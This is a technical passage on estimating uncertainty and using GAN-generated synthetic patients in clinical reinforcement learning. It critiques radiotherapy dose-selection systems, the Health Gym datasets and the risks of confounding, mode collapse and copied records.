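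Gal and Ghahramani argued that leaving dropout on during prediction approximates Bayesian inference, which keeps a range of models consistent with the data and gives each a probability. They trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and extended the predictions well beyond the data. With dropout off, a network predicted an implausible value with high confidence. With dropout on, the prediction was still implausible, but its wide spread showed that it was uncertain. Any network already trained with dropout can use the method without retraining.

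### Does the spread shrink with more patients?

For a policy that has to avoid poorly tested doses, the spread should be large when six patients have received a dose and small when 600 have. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that with dropout at a fixed rate, the spread may not shrink as data are added. If every record in a dataset appears 100 times instead of once, the average error for any set of weights is unchanged, so training has the same best solution and the spread stays the same.

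In the penalty formula, the spread across masks is the square root of the second term, which depends on the dropout rate and the units' contributions but not directly on the number of patients. If 128 units contribute equally to a predicted rise of 20 mmHg, 20 per cent dropout in that layer gives a spread of about 0.9 mmHg, whether the model was trained on six patients or 6,000. Adding real patients would change the contributions, but it would not necessarily make the spread approach zero.

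Osband and colleagues call their proof "somewhat contrived", and duplicated records are an odd test. The model should become more certain if the copies stand for new patients who happened to respond identically, but not if they are literal copies.

The main reply is to let the dropout rate depend on the data. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, agreed that a network with a fixed rate can reduce the spread of its predictions only by shrinking its weights, which would make the predictions less accurate. Their method learns a rate for each layer during training. One term in the training objective pushes the rate towards 50 per cent, but has less influence as the number of records grows.

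They tested the method on points scattered around a straight line. With 10 points, the learned dropout rates were near 50 per cent, and with 10,000 they fell to between 20 and 40 per cent. The spread shrank as well. *Deep Insights* proves that in linear regression the best dropout rate falls to zero as the amount of data grows without limit.

These replies answer the objection in principle but are of limited help with small clinical datasets. Osband and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees how fast the estimated uncertainty approaches the right value. *Deep Insights* also reports an experiment in which the objective favoured a dropout rate of 50 per cent although the network predicted new data better without dropout. *Variational Bayesian dropout*, by Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, later identified flaws in the Bayesian interpretation itself, which Ghahramani had helped to propose.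 One flaw is that the objective is not always mathematically well defined.

A learned dropout rate also applies to a whole layer, while coverage varies from dose to dose. In the surgical patient's state, the same network with the same dropout rates would make the predictions for both the usual treatment and the rare one. The spread could still differ because the two doses activate different units, but the learned rate reflects the size of the whole dataset, not the six patients.

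### Ensembles and the six survivors

An *ensemble* is a set of models trained separately on the same problem, and their disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. In a common version, the *bootstrap*, each model is trained on a different random resample of the patients, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all.

When several networks are each trained on a resampled group of patients, their disagreement usually shrinks as the number of patients grows, unlike the variation produced by dropout at a fixed rate. Suppose individual responses to a vasopressor have a standard deviation of 12 mmHg. Averages from resampled groups of six patients then typically differ from the true average by about 5 mmHg, and averages from groups of 600 by about 0.5 mmHg. However, researchers have to train several networks instead of one.

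The bootstrap nevertheless fails on the AI Clinician's rare treatment. All six patients who received it survived, so every resample also has 100 per cent survival and the models agree perfectly. For the usual treatment, which 148 of 161 patients survived, the resampled rates vary by about 2 percentage points. A policy that avoided disagreement would therefore favour the six-patient treatment, because it would appear safer.

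Osband and colleagues identified this general weakness of resampling, which cannot produce uncertainty that is absent from the observed data. They instead give each model its own fixed random function, called a prior, and train a network to correct it. The corrections cancel the random functions where data are plentiful, so the models agree there, but where data are scarce the random functions still affect the predictions and the models disagree.

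A rough equivalent for a table of counts is to give each model two imaginary patients per treatment, with randomly chosen outcomes. Estimated survival then ranges from 75 to 100 per cent across models for the rare treatment, but only from 91 to 92 per cent for the usual one. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) develops a formal version of this idea for neural networks. Its method becomes a form of bootstrap as the weight of the prior falls to zero.

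Each model in an ensemble also makes consistent errors over a rollout, so one that overestimates blood pressure at every step drifts away from the others. If dropout uses a new mask at each step, the errors partly cancel and the spread across rollouts understates the uncertainty. A researcher can avoid this by keeping the same mask for the whole rollout.

These arguments favour using ensembles with priors, rather than dropout at a fixed rate, to judge rarely used doses. The experiments by Osband and colleagues are weaker evidence for medicine, because their algorithms could try actions and collect new data, which a policy trained on hospital records cannot do.

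Neither dropout nor an ensemble detects confounding, because the thinned networks and the ensemble's models are all trained on the same distorted records and can all make the same mistake.

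## What happens when a generative adversarial network supplies the missing patients?

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, can produce any number of artificial patients, whereas dropout varies how a network processes the patients it already has. Radiotherapy researchers have used GANs this way since 2017 because their trials followed only about a hundred patients. Generated patients can help an algorithm search a patient model more thoroughly, but all their information about the effect of radiation comes from the same few real patients.

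### How the two networks train each other

A GAN consists of a *generator*, which turns random numbers into an artificial record, and a *discriminator*, which estimates the probability that a record is real. Training alternates between them. The computer adjusts the discriminator to separate real records from generated ones, then adjusts the generator so that its records get higher probabilities. Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced GANs in 2014, combined the two aims in one objective, which *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) gives as

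$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Here x is a real record, z is the random input, G(z) is a generated record, and D is the discriminator's probability. Training the discriminator raises this quantity, and training the generator lowers it.

Suppose 70 per cent of real patients carry a certain gene variant, but only 50 per cent of generated patients do. Given equal numbers of real and generated records, the best possible discriminator gives a record with the variant a probability of being real of 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or 0.58, and a record without it 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 0.38. Records with the variant pass as real more easily, so the next adjustment makes the generator produce more of them. Once the generated share reaches 70 per cent, both probabilities are 0.5, and producing more of either kind no longer helps generated records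 pass as real.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the adversarial objective reaches its optimum exactly when the generated records have the same distribution as the real ones. If the dataset holds 67 patients, the discriminator has only those 67 as real examples, so a generator that reached the optimum would reproduce them. New patients appear only because real networks fall short of the optimum and fill the gaps between records. How they fill a gap depends on the design and training of the networks, because the dataset contains no patients there.

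### What the Wasserstein version changes

GAN training often fails, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes two common ways this happens. In *mode collapse*, the generator produces only the few kinds of record that the discriminator classifies as real, for example only patients with small tumours. With *vanishing gradients*, the discriminator classifies records with such high confidence that small changes to the generator barely alter the discriminator's output, so the gradients are too small to guide training.

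The original objective contributes to the second problem. As *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains, training on it resembles minimising the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, a measure of how little two distributions overlap. The divergence can be scaled to run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose real patients' lungs absorb 14 to 18 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed radiation) and generated patients' lungs absorb 28 to 32 Gy. Moving the generated range down to 20 to 24 Gy makes the generated patients more realistic, but the ranges still don't overlap, so the divergence stays at 1.

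The Wasserstein version instead uses the average distance one would have to move the generated records to make them match the real ones. In this example, that distance falls from 14 Gy to 6 Gy. A *critic* replaces the discriminator and gives each record a score with no upper or lower limit. It is trained to widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated records. The critic could widen this gap indefinitely by scaling up all its scores, so the method limits how steeply a score can change as a record changes. When the maximum slope is 1, the largest possible gap equals the Wasserstein distance.

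The first Wasserstein GANs enforced this limit by clipping the critic's weights to a narrow range. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, traced poor samples and failed training to the clipping, and replaced it with a penalty on the slope. In the form that *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) gives, the critic minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}[D(\tilde x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\left[\left(\lVert\nabla_{\hat x}D(\hat x)\rVert_2-1\right)^2\right]$$

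where $\tilde x$ is a generated record, x is a real one, and $\hat x$ is a random point on the line between the two. The last term grows when the slope at that point differs from 1, and λ sets its weight.

The penalty made training stable for many kinds of network, and the later radiotherapy studies adopted it. But Gulrajani and colleagues worked with large image collections, one of which has 50,000 training images. Stable training brings the generator closer to the distribution of the training data, and with 67 patients that distribution may be far from that of the patient population.

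### The 2017 lung-cancer system

Tseng and colleagues built the first of these systems in 2017, from the records of 114 patients with non-small-cell lung cancer. A standard course of radiotherapy for this disease delivers about 60 Gy in 30 daily sessions over six weeks. The researchers wanted to use measurements from the first four weeks to choose the daily dose for the last two. Too little radiation lets the tumour grow back, and too much can cause *pneumonitis*, an inflammation of the lungs.

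Nine variables described each patient's state: four signalling proteins in the blood, three measurements from PET scans, and the doses absorbed by the tumour and the lungs. A GAN learned the distribution of the patient data and generated synthetic records from it. A transition network, fitted to both the real and synthetic records, predicted how a patient would change after a given dose. A deep Q-network, a neural-network form of Q-learning, then used that model to search for the best daily dose between 1 and 5 Gy.

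The reward was at first the chance of controlling the tumour without pneumonitis, estimated as

$$P^+=P(\text{control})\times\left(1-P(\text{pneumonitis})\right)$$

On 34 test patients from a trial that had adjusted doses during treatment, the system's doses differed from the clinicians' by 0.76 Gy per session (root mean square) and were generally lower. The researchers then changed the reward to put more weight on tumour control:

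$$R=\begin{cases}P(\text{control})\times\left(1-0.8\,P(\text{pneumonitis})\right)&\text{if }P(\text{pneumonitis})<17.2\%\\0&\text{if }P(\text{pneumonitis})>17.2\%\end{cases}$$

The 17.2 per cent limit came from the trial's protocol. Suppose one dose gives a 60 per cent chance of control and a 10 per cent risk of pneumonitis, and a higher dose raises these to 64 and 16 per cent. The lower dose scores slightly better under the original reward, 0.540 to 0.538, but the higher dose scores better under the new one, 0.558 to 0.552.

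With the new reward, the difference from the clinicians' doses fell to 0.5 Gy per session, or 5 Gy over the ten remaining sessions if it were always in the same direction. This is weak evidence that the model had learned how patients respond, because the original doses were lower than the clinicians' and the researchers then changed the reward in a way that raises doses. The closer match mainly shows that the reward can be tuned to reproduce clinical habits.

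### How to score a dose that nobody gave

The researchers also rated each decision as good, bad or potentially good.

| | Good | Bad | Potentially good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 19 | 15 | 0 |
| Deep Q-network | 17 | 4 | 13 |

Far fewer of the system's decisions are counted as bad, but the two rows measure different things. Clinicians' decisions count as good or bad according to what happened to the patient. Nobody received the system's doses, so the researchers had to guess whether they would have helped. A 2021 version of the rules by Niraula and colleagues uses "unsure" in place of "potentially good".

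| What happened to the patient | Clinicians' dose | System's dose |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour controlled, no pneumonitis | Good | Good if within 0.5 Gy of the clinicians' dose, otherwise unsure |
| Tumour not controlled, no pneumonitis | Bad | Good if higher, otherwise bad |
| Tumour controlled, pneumonitis | Bad | Good if lower, otherwise bad |
| Tumour not controlled, pneumonitis | Bad | Good if lower by more than 0.1 Gy, otherwise bad |

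When a patient does badly, the scoring always rates the clinicians' dose as bad, even if no dose could have saved the patient. It rates the system's dose as good if the system moved the dose in the approved direction, even by only 0.2 Gy. When a patient does well, the scoring cannot rate the system's dose as bad, even if that dose would have caused severe pneumonitis.

If the 2017 study used "potentially good" to mean the same as "unsure", the counts can be broken down by patient outcome. For 13 of the 19 patients who did well, the system chose a dose noticeably different from the one that had worked, and for the other six it chose a similar dose. For 11 of the 15 who did badly, it moved the dose in the approved direction. The second result is more interesting, but whether those 11 patients would have done better depends on the assumption behind the rules that more radiation always raises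 both tumour control and the risk of pneumonitis.

### The 2021 system and its outside patients

Niraula and colleagues reduced the state to five variables and trained on 67 patients. About half had received a standard dose and the other half more, up to 85.8 Gy in total. A Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty generated 4,000 more patients.

The generated records had a narrower role than in 2017. Each one described a patient's state at week four, without a treatment history or outcome. Niraula and colleagues fitted the transition and outcome models to the real patients and used the generated ones only as extra starting points for training the Q-network. The generated patients therefore could neither distort nor improve the estimate of a dose's effect.

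The researchers tested the system on 174 patients from a separate trial, RTOG 0617. The table gives the results for the plain deep-learning version.

| | Clinicians, 67 training patients | System, 67 training patients | Clinicians, 174 outside patients | System, 174 outside patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 58% | 26% | 41% |
| Bad | 51% | 19% | 74% | 46% |
| Unsure | 0% | 22% | 0% | 13% |

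From the gaps between the "good" rows, the researchers concluded that the system could improve decisions by at least about 10 per cent. The scoring rules cannot support that. Imagine tossing a coin for each patient and raising or lowering the clinicians' dose by 0.2 Gy. Every patient who did well would count as a good decision, because the change is under 0.5 Gy, and so would half of those who did badly. The coin would score about 75 per cent good on the training patients and 63 per cent on the outside patients, well above the system. (The comparison flatters the coin, which starts from the clinicians' dose. The system had to find its dose without seeing theirs.)

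Only patients who did badly can produce a bad mark, so it is fairer to read the table for those patients alone. In the training group, the system moved the dose in the wrong direction for 19 of every 51 such patients (37 per cent). In the outside group, it did so for 46 of every 74 (62 per cent), which is worse than chance. Two other versions, which made the final choice of dose with a simulated or a real quantum processor, did little better, at 58 and 61 per cent.

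Overfitting to the 67 patients may explain part of this fall, but the tested system also differed from the original. The outside records lacked three of the five variables, so Niraula and colleagues retrained the policy using only radiation doses and replaced the patient-specific outcome predictions with average curves. The outside trial also recorded only a more severe grade of pneumonitis. The test therefore doesn't show how the original system would perform on new patients, or whether the generated records helped or harmed it.

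The choice of trial also undermines the other measure, similarity to the clinicians' doses. RTOG 0617 randomly assigned patients to 60 or 74 Gy, so the "clinical decision" for each outside patient was random. The assigned doses were equivalent to 2 Gy per session in the last two weeks for 96 patients and 3.11 Gy for 78. The three versions of the system differed from these doses by 0.66 to 0.71 Gy, more than the 0.55 Gy difference that giving everyone 2.5 Gy would have produced.

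Because patients were randomly assigned, the trial is a good test of the assumption that more radiation gives better tumour control, and the result went against it. Patients assigned to 74 Gy died sooner on average, and their tumours were no better controlled. The average curve in the 2021 model predicts that raising the tumour's absorbed dose from 60 to 74 Gy increases the chance of control from 54 to 65 per cent. The 74 Gy course took longer and exposed healthy organs to more radiation, so the trial does not prove that extra dose never helps a tumour, but it gives little support for marking a higher dose as good whenever a tumour grew back.

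The reward made the policy sensitive to small errors in these predictions. It added 10 points if the predicted chance of control exceeded 70 per cent and the predicted risk of pneumonitis was below 17.2 per cent, and 5 points if only the looser thresholds were met, with control above 50 per cent and risk below 50 per cent. At a risk of 17 per cent, raising predicted control from 69 to 71 per cent nearly doubles the reward, from 5.6 to 10.6. Estimates from 67 patients are not precise to two percentage points, so a policy can receive the higher reward because of an error in the model.

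### A model in which the response can only rise

In 2023, Niraula, Sun and colleagues extended the work to 13 variables and added patients with liver cancer (*A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making*). They had complete records for 67 lung patients and 71 liver patients. Their outcome model was a *graph neural network*, which has fewer connections to learn because it passes information only between variables that an earlier analysis had found to be related.

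A single graph network predicted responses that contradict radiation biology, with the predicted effect of a higher daily dose going the wrong way. The researchers blamed small samples and large differences between patients. Their remedy, which the 2021 system had used with ordinary networks, was to fix the shape of the response in advance:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(g-\mu)/T}}$$

Here p is the probability of tumour control or of a complication, and g is the dose absorbed by the tumour or the healthy organ. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, without which p would fall as g rises.) Two graph networks estimate μ, the dose at which p is one half, and T, which sets how gradually p rises. Because T is positive, p can only increase with dose.

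The system also calculates absorbed dose from a formula, as its predecessor did. In the 2021 version, raising the daily dose from 2 to 3 Gy multiplies the effective dose per session by 1.63 for the tumour and by 1.75 for the lungs, which are more sensitive to large single doses. Such formulas add knowledge from outside the 67 records, which a GAN trained on those records cannot do.

Fixing the shape did not clearly improve predictions. For lung patients, the AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.73 for tumour control and rose from 0.73 to 0.79 for pneumonitis, with standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.18 across test splits. The recommended doses moved closer to the clinicians', with the difference falling from 0.97 to 0.61 Gy per session. Among lung patients who had done badly, the share of recommendations scored as good rose from 59 to 74 per cent.

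That improvement in the score arises partly because the new model enforces an assumption that the scoring rules also make, that more dose raises both tumour control and complications. A system that enforces this assumption will score better whether or not the assumption holds for a given patient.

The liver data show how this can fail. Most patients with bad outcomes had received lower doses in the second phase of treatment, and those whose livers absorbed the most radiation had no toxicity. Niraula and colleagues point out that some patients start with poor liver function and suffer toxicity at lower doses. If doctors gave these patients less radiation because of their poor liver function, the data are confounded by indication. Forcing the curve to slope upwards corrects the direction of the effect but doesn't determine its size, which is needed to choose the best dose. The fitted curves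 for liver patients were flatter than the researchers expected, and there was little data to fit them to, with only seven cases of toxicity and one tumour that grew back.

The 2021 policy could adjust a simulated patient's dose up to ten times, although the real decision comes once, at week four. The 2023 version simulates only that decision, so prediction errors cannot compound. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* reports the developers' later study of the tool with clinicians.

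### Do 4,000 generated patients add any evidence?

A generator's output depends only on the records used to train it and on random numbers, and random numbers contain nothing about cancer. If θ stands for the true effect of radiation, information theory expresses this as

$$I(\theta;\text{generated patients})\le I(\theta;\text{real patients})$$

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The rule, known as the data processing inequality, holds for any generator, however advanced, as long as it learned only from those patients. A generator that had also learned from other hospitals' patients could add information, but the information would come from those patients.

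The danger comes from counting the generated patients as if they were real. A standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent patients, so going from 67 to 4,067 appears to divide it by

$$\sqrt{4067/67}\approx7.8$$

Treatment controlled the tumours of 47 of the 67 training patients, or 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 59 to 81 per cent. If the generated patients had outcomes in the same proportion and an analyst counted all 4,067 real and generated patients, the interval would narrow to 69 to 72 per cent, even though only 67 real patients had been treated.

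The same error can turn chance into an apparent treatment effect. Suppose half of the 67 patients received a standard dose and half a higher one, and the true rate of control is 70 per cent for both. The observed rates will differ by at least 10 percentage points more than a third of the time. A 10-point gap is smaller than its standard error in a sample this size, so a careful analyst would ignore it. A GAN trained on dose and outcome would copy the gap into its records, and among 4,000 generated patients the gap would be about seven times its apparent standard error. Even though the doses work equally well, a standard test on all 4,067 records would give a significant result about 80 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5.

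*The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (Decruyenaere et al., 2023) found this problem in simulations. Analysing synthetic records as if they were real produced unacceptably many false positives, even where the estimates were right on average. A correction proposed by other researchers did not solve the problem for deep generative models, which include GANs. As the original dataset grows, estimates based on these models approach the truth more slowly than the correction assumes, so the corrected standard errors are still too small. The basic reason for the false positives, given in *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (2024), is that standard confidence intervals ignore the size of the original dataset.

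The radiotherapy studies did not calculate confidence intervals from generated patients, so they avoided the plainest form of this mistake. The 2017 design is still vulnerable to it because its transition network learned from real and generated records together. Training minimises the average error over all records, so if generated records greatly outnumber real ones, the network mostly learns the GAN's version of how patients respond to radiation, including any chance patterns the GAN has copied.

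### What generated patients may be good for

In the two later systems, the GAN generates patient states and the patient model predicts how each would respond to a dose. The Q-network has to learn the best dose for every state a patient might be in, and 67 states give it little to train on. Dividing five variables into ten levels each gives 100,000 combinations, and doing the same with 13 variables gives ten trillion. A GAN concentrates training on combinations that resemble real patients.

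This is a reasonable use, but it solves a computing problem and adds no evidence about patients. Niraula and colleagues take much the same view, saying that the policy's task is to learn the patient model and that starting states drawn evenly from the whole range would work "just as fine" with more computation. They also considered generating outcomes along with states, but judged that impossible to do correctly with so few patients and such rare events. More training fits the policy more closely to the patient model, including the model's errors.

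The generated patients also did not closely resemble the real ones in every respect. For the 2023 lung patients, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between real and generated values ranged from 0.07 for one gene variant to 0.60 for the dose absorbed by the tumour, the variable that matters most for choosing a dose. Two flat distributions of equal width that overlap by 40 per cent have a divergence of 0.60. Small samples inflate the measure, so some of the gap may be noise. The comparison also covers only one variable at a time, so a generator could match every variable and still pair high tumour doses with implausibly low lung doses. A low divergence would not show that the generated patients were new, because exact copies of the 67 real patients would score 0.

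A better argument for the 2017 design is that generated records can smooth a transition model. A flexible network fitted to a hundred patients may predict very different responses for similar patients, and adding artificial patients between them discourages this, much as dropout does. Predictions for new patients could then improve even without new evidence. This only helps if the true response is smooth. If a patient's lungs tolerate radiation up to some dose and then deteriorate quickly, smoothing hides the threshold that matters most for a safe policy.

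An *ablation*, in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure what changes, could show whether the GAN helps. For the 2017 design, they would fit one transition network to real records alone, one to real and generated records, and one to real records with a simpler form of smoothing such as dropout. They would compare the networks' predictions on patients left out of the training data for both the networks and the GAN. For the later designs, they would keep the patient model fixed and train a policy from each of four sets of states: the 67 real ones, slightly altered copies of them, evenly spread ones and GAN-generated ones.

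Holding out a fifth of 67 patients leaves only 13 for testing, too few to detect a modest difference. A simulated population with a known response to radiation would avoid this problem. Researchers could draw 67 simulated patients from it, build the whole system with and without the GAN, and repeat this hundreds of times to see which policies gave the simulated population better outcomes.

Neither the 2021 nor the 2023 study made such a comparison. The 2021 study compared ways of selecting the dose and the 2023 study compared outcome networks, but every version used generated patients. The 2023 study trained its policies only on generated patients and tested them on the real ones. The GAN and the outcome model had both been trained on those same real patients, however, so the policies had already learned from them indirectly and the test was not independent.

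## What are the risks of training on synthetic patient trajectories?

The radiotherapy researchers generated patients for use in their own systems. Other groups generate whole courses of treatment, with measurements and doses at every step, and publish them so that anyone can train a policy without access to hospital records. These *synthetic trajectories* can look realistic, but training on them can still lead a policy to choose the wrong treatment.

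### Realistic records can give the wrong answer

A synthetic dataset can be accurate in three respects. Each variable can have the right distribution, so that the right share of patients receive a drug and the right share die. The variables can change together over time as they do in real patients. The dataset can also correctly show how patients would respond to treatments that doctors did not give them, which is information a policy needs to improve on the doctors' choices.

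In the earlier hospital example, the treatment saves lives, but treated patients die more often because doctors mostly treat severe cases. If the database omits severity, a policy trained on synthetic data will learn to treat nobody, even if the synthetic data match every statistic in the database.

A generator that simulated the response to treatment correctly would produce records that look less realistic. If doctors assigned the treatment at random, treated patients would die less often than untreated ones, but in the hospital's records they die more often. A discriminator could easily tell the two kinds of record apart, so adversarial training would push the generator back towards the misleading pattern in the hospital's records.

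*Improving the Generation and Evaluation of Synthetic Data* (2025) says that synthetic data with treatments should preserve the patients' characteristics, the way doctors choose treatments, and the way outcomes depend on both. It adds that data that meet these conditions may still not support causal conclusions. *OncoSynth* (2026), a generator for cancer data, models characteristics, treatments, and outcomes separately and checks whether synthetic patients give the same estimated treatment effects as the original ones. A match shows that the generator has preserved the estimates, along with any confounding in them.

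### The Health Gym

Kokosi and Harron (2022), in *Synthetic data in medical research*, point out that access to real patient records can be slow and expensive. Synthetic records let researchers write and test their code while they wait, share data so that others can check their methods, and train students without exposing anyone's medical history. Kokosi and Harron are less sure that anyone should base decisions on such data.

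Kuo, Polizzotto and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to reinforcement learning in *The Health Gym*. They released three datasets, each with as many synthetic patients as its source had real ones.

| | Acute hypotension (low blood pressure) | Sepsis | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-III | EuResist database |
| Patients | 3,910 | 2,164 | 8,916 |
| Time step | 1 hour | 4 hours | 1 month |
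| Length of each synthetic record | 48 hours | 80 hours | 60 months |
| Variables that passed the main realism test | 17 of 20 | 43 of 44 | 12 of 13 |

The generator is a Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty, built from recurrent networks so that it can produce sequences. To keep the variables changing together realistically, the researchers added a second term to its training objective:

$$L_G=-\mathbb{E}[D(G(z))]+\lambda\sum_{i>j}\left|r_{ij}^{\text{syn}}-r_{ij}^{\text{real}}\right|$$

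The first term rewards records that the critic scores as realistic. The second penalizes every difference between the synthetic and real correlations $r_{ij}$ of two variables.

The main realism test compared each variable's distribution in the real and synthetic data. Few variables failed, but two that did are very important for treatment. Vasopressor dose, which failed in the sepsis data, is one of the two treatments a policy has to choose. Viral load, which failed in the HIV data, shows whether the drugs are working. About a quarter of the synthetic sepsis steps have vasopressor doses between 0.0002 and 0.0017 micrograms per kilogram per minute, far below what doctors would give. For comparison, the AI Clinician recommended 0.13 for the recovering surgical patient.

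The sepsis data also have no variable for whether the patient survived, and every synthetic record lasts 80 hours, whereas real ones lasted between 8 and 80. The AI Clinician's reward depends on survival, so a researcher cannot use these data alone to train a policy on that reward.

Kuo and colleagues then trained one policy on each real dataset and one on its synthetic counterpart, using a model-free method that stays close to the recorded treatments. The two policies looked similar in how often they chose each treatment for hypotension and sepsis, but not for HIV. The policy trained on synthetic HIV data chose one drug combination 23.73 per cent of the time, while the policy trained on real data never chose it. The synthetic-data policy chose another combination 0.02 per cent of the time, compared with 16.90 per cent for the real-data policy.

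This comparison can miss large differences because it counts treatments, not who receives them. In the example hospital, a policy that treats only severe cases and one that treats only mild cases would both treat 500 patients, so they would look identical in this test. But 220 patients would die under the first and 310 under the second. Two policies can also agree because the same confounding biased both. Kuo and colleagues say that their datasets should not replace real ones, and plan for outside researchers to develop methods on synthetic data and then test them on real data.

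### How the HIV generator lost patients

The follow-up study *Generating Synthetic Clinical Data that Capture Class Imbalanced Distributions* (Kuo, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) attributed the poor HIV results to mode collapse. The generator had produced mostly men who were white or of "other" ethnicity, and had underrepresented groups such as Asian men and African women. Gender and ethnicity had each passed the realism test, which checks one variable at a time. The study also compared seven generators on how many categories of each variable appear in their synthetic data. All seven scored at least 0.90 out of 1, although most had the same problem.

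To fix this, the researchers trained another network to compress real records into short lists of numbers and stored up to 10,000 of these lists. The generator now starts from a stored list with added noise, instead of from random numbers alone. With this change, the synthetic data included both genders in every ethnic group. When the store held only 25 lists, the generator again had trouble producing Asian patients.

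The policy trained on the collapsed data chose one drug combination, which includes nevirapine, in 48.97 per cent of its decisions. The policy trained on the improved data was closer to the one trained on real data, including when the researchers used only African patients.

Mode collapse is probably not the whole explanation. In the original Health Gym study, a policy trained on data from the same type of generator chose the same nevirapine combination only 0.02 per cent of the time. The two studies described the patient's state with different variables, and that alone may account for the different policies. Nevirapine appears in just 0.19 per cent of the published synthetic records, so a policy that prescribes it in almost half of its decisions is choosing a rare treatment disproportionately often, as the AI Clinician did.

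Kuo's later work focuses more on whether synthetic data are useful. In *Masked Clinical Modelling*, Kuo (2024) wrote that the field had concentrated on visual and statistical realism and often neglected whether models give the same results when trained on synthetic data as on real data. *Attention-Based Synthetic Data Generation for Calibration-Enhanced Survival Analysis* (2025) applies the resulting method to chronic kidney disease and aims to preserve hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which groups of patients have an event such as death. *Synthetic but Not Realistic* (2026) also cites a cardiovascular dataset that Kuo simulated from a causal diagram for teaching. The true effects in such data are known because the researcher chose them.

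### Copied patients

A generator can also copy rare patients' records instead of losing them. Kokosi and Harron note that it is hard to represent people with rare diseases accurately without reproducing their records. If only one patient in a database received an unusual treatment, the generator can omit that patient's record, which removes the evidence, or copy it, which threatens the patient's privacy. It can also blend the record with those of other patients, which creates a response to treatment that nobody had.

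The Health Gym's tests would not reliably detect copying. One test confirmed that no synthetic record was identical to a real one, but a record that differed only in the last decimal place of one measurement would pass. The other test estimated the chance of matching a synthetic patient to a real person through traits such as age and gender:

$$\text{risk}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{I_s}{F_s}$$

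S is the number of synthetic patients, and $F_s$ is the number of real patients with the same traits as synthetic patient s. $I_s$ is 1 if there are any such patients and 0 otherwise.

For HIV, the only traits were gender, with two categories, and ethnicity, with four, which make eight groups. If a generator copied all 8,916 patients, each group would add 1 to the sum, and the estimated risk would be 8/8,916, or 0.09 per cent. That is a hundredth of the 9 per cent limit the researchers adopted from medicines regulators. The estimated risk rose from 0.041 per cent for the original synthetic data to 0.084 per cent for the improved data, probably because the rare groups had returned. A better test would keep some real patients out of training and check whether the synthetic patients resemble the training patients more closely than the held-out ones.

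### Treatments that nobody received

The real HIV data contain 50 drug combinations. The Health Gym splits each combination into five variables, which can be combined in 6 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 2 = 1,152 ways. No patient in those data received any of the other 1,102, but a generator can still produce them with plausible viral loads.

Someone with the real records can check whether any patient received a combination, but in synthetic data the count depends on the generator. The AI Clinician's rule against treatments used fewer than five times in a given state would not exclude a treatment that no real patient received in that state if the generator had produced 50 cases of it. Synthetic data can also make estimates look too precise, as in the radiotherapy example. The HIV dataset has 534,960 monthly records, 61 per cent more than the real one, although no additional people were treated. Publishers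 could reduce both problems by releasing a table of how many real patients received each treatment, with small counts grouped to protect privacy.

### Training on the output of other models

If researchers train each new generator on the previous one's output, rare patients can disappear even without mode collapse. Suppose six patients out of several thousand received a certain treatment, and each generator reproduces the proportions in its training data perfectly. By chance, the next dataset might contain four such patients or nine. If it contains none, no later generator can produce any. The chance that the treatment has vanished is about 0.2 per cent after one round, 15 per cent after five and 36 per cent after ten.

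Researchers call this kind of deterioration *model collapse*. Real generators also make systematic errors, which can build up from one round to the next. Including the original records in every round keeps the six patients from disappearing completely but doesn't correct the generator's errors.

A single round of training on generated data can be useful. *MediSim* (Theodorou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that fills in missing parts of patient records, including later visits, medications and doctors' notes. It predicts one medical code at a time from earlier visits and the codes already listed for the current visit. The researchers then train it further with a network that rewards realistic records.

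In one experiment, models learned to identify the 25 most common medical codes from discharge notes and were then tested on real notes. They were scored by F1, which combines how many of the correct codes a model finds with how many of its answers are right. A perfect score is 1. Models trained on real notes scored 0.582, those trained on synthetic notes scored 0.520, and those trained on both scored 0.602.

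Another experiment used insurance claims from 90,000 patients for training and validation. The researchers kept each training patient's first ten visits, used MediSim to simulate the later ones, and trained models to predict chronic illnesses. Adding the simulated visits raised the average F1 score from 0.316 to 0.498 (the paper's introduction gives 0.522), close to the result with complete real records. MediSim had learned from other patients' full records, so the simulated visits added real information from outside the shortened records. A simpler language model did slightly better at the same task.

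The gains were smaller in intensive care. Adding simulated procedures and medications to records that had only diagnoses raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.262, and the gains were larger for common diseases than for rare ones.

### What a test on real patients misses

These experiments use a standard check for synthetic data: training a model on synthetic patients and testing it on real ones. The check works for prediction because doctors' habits are useful clues to what will happen next. MediSim generates medications the same way as diagnoses, so it forecasts what doctors will prescribe. The experiments did not test whether MediSim correctly predicts what would happen if doctors prescribed something else.

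Xu (2026), in *Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference*, shows mathematically why a model can pass this check and still be wrong about treatment. The average squared error that a model adds to the unavoidable error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta_m(W)^2\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\pi(W)\,(1-\pi(W))\,\Delta_\tau(W)^2\right]$$

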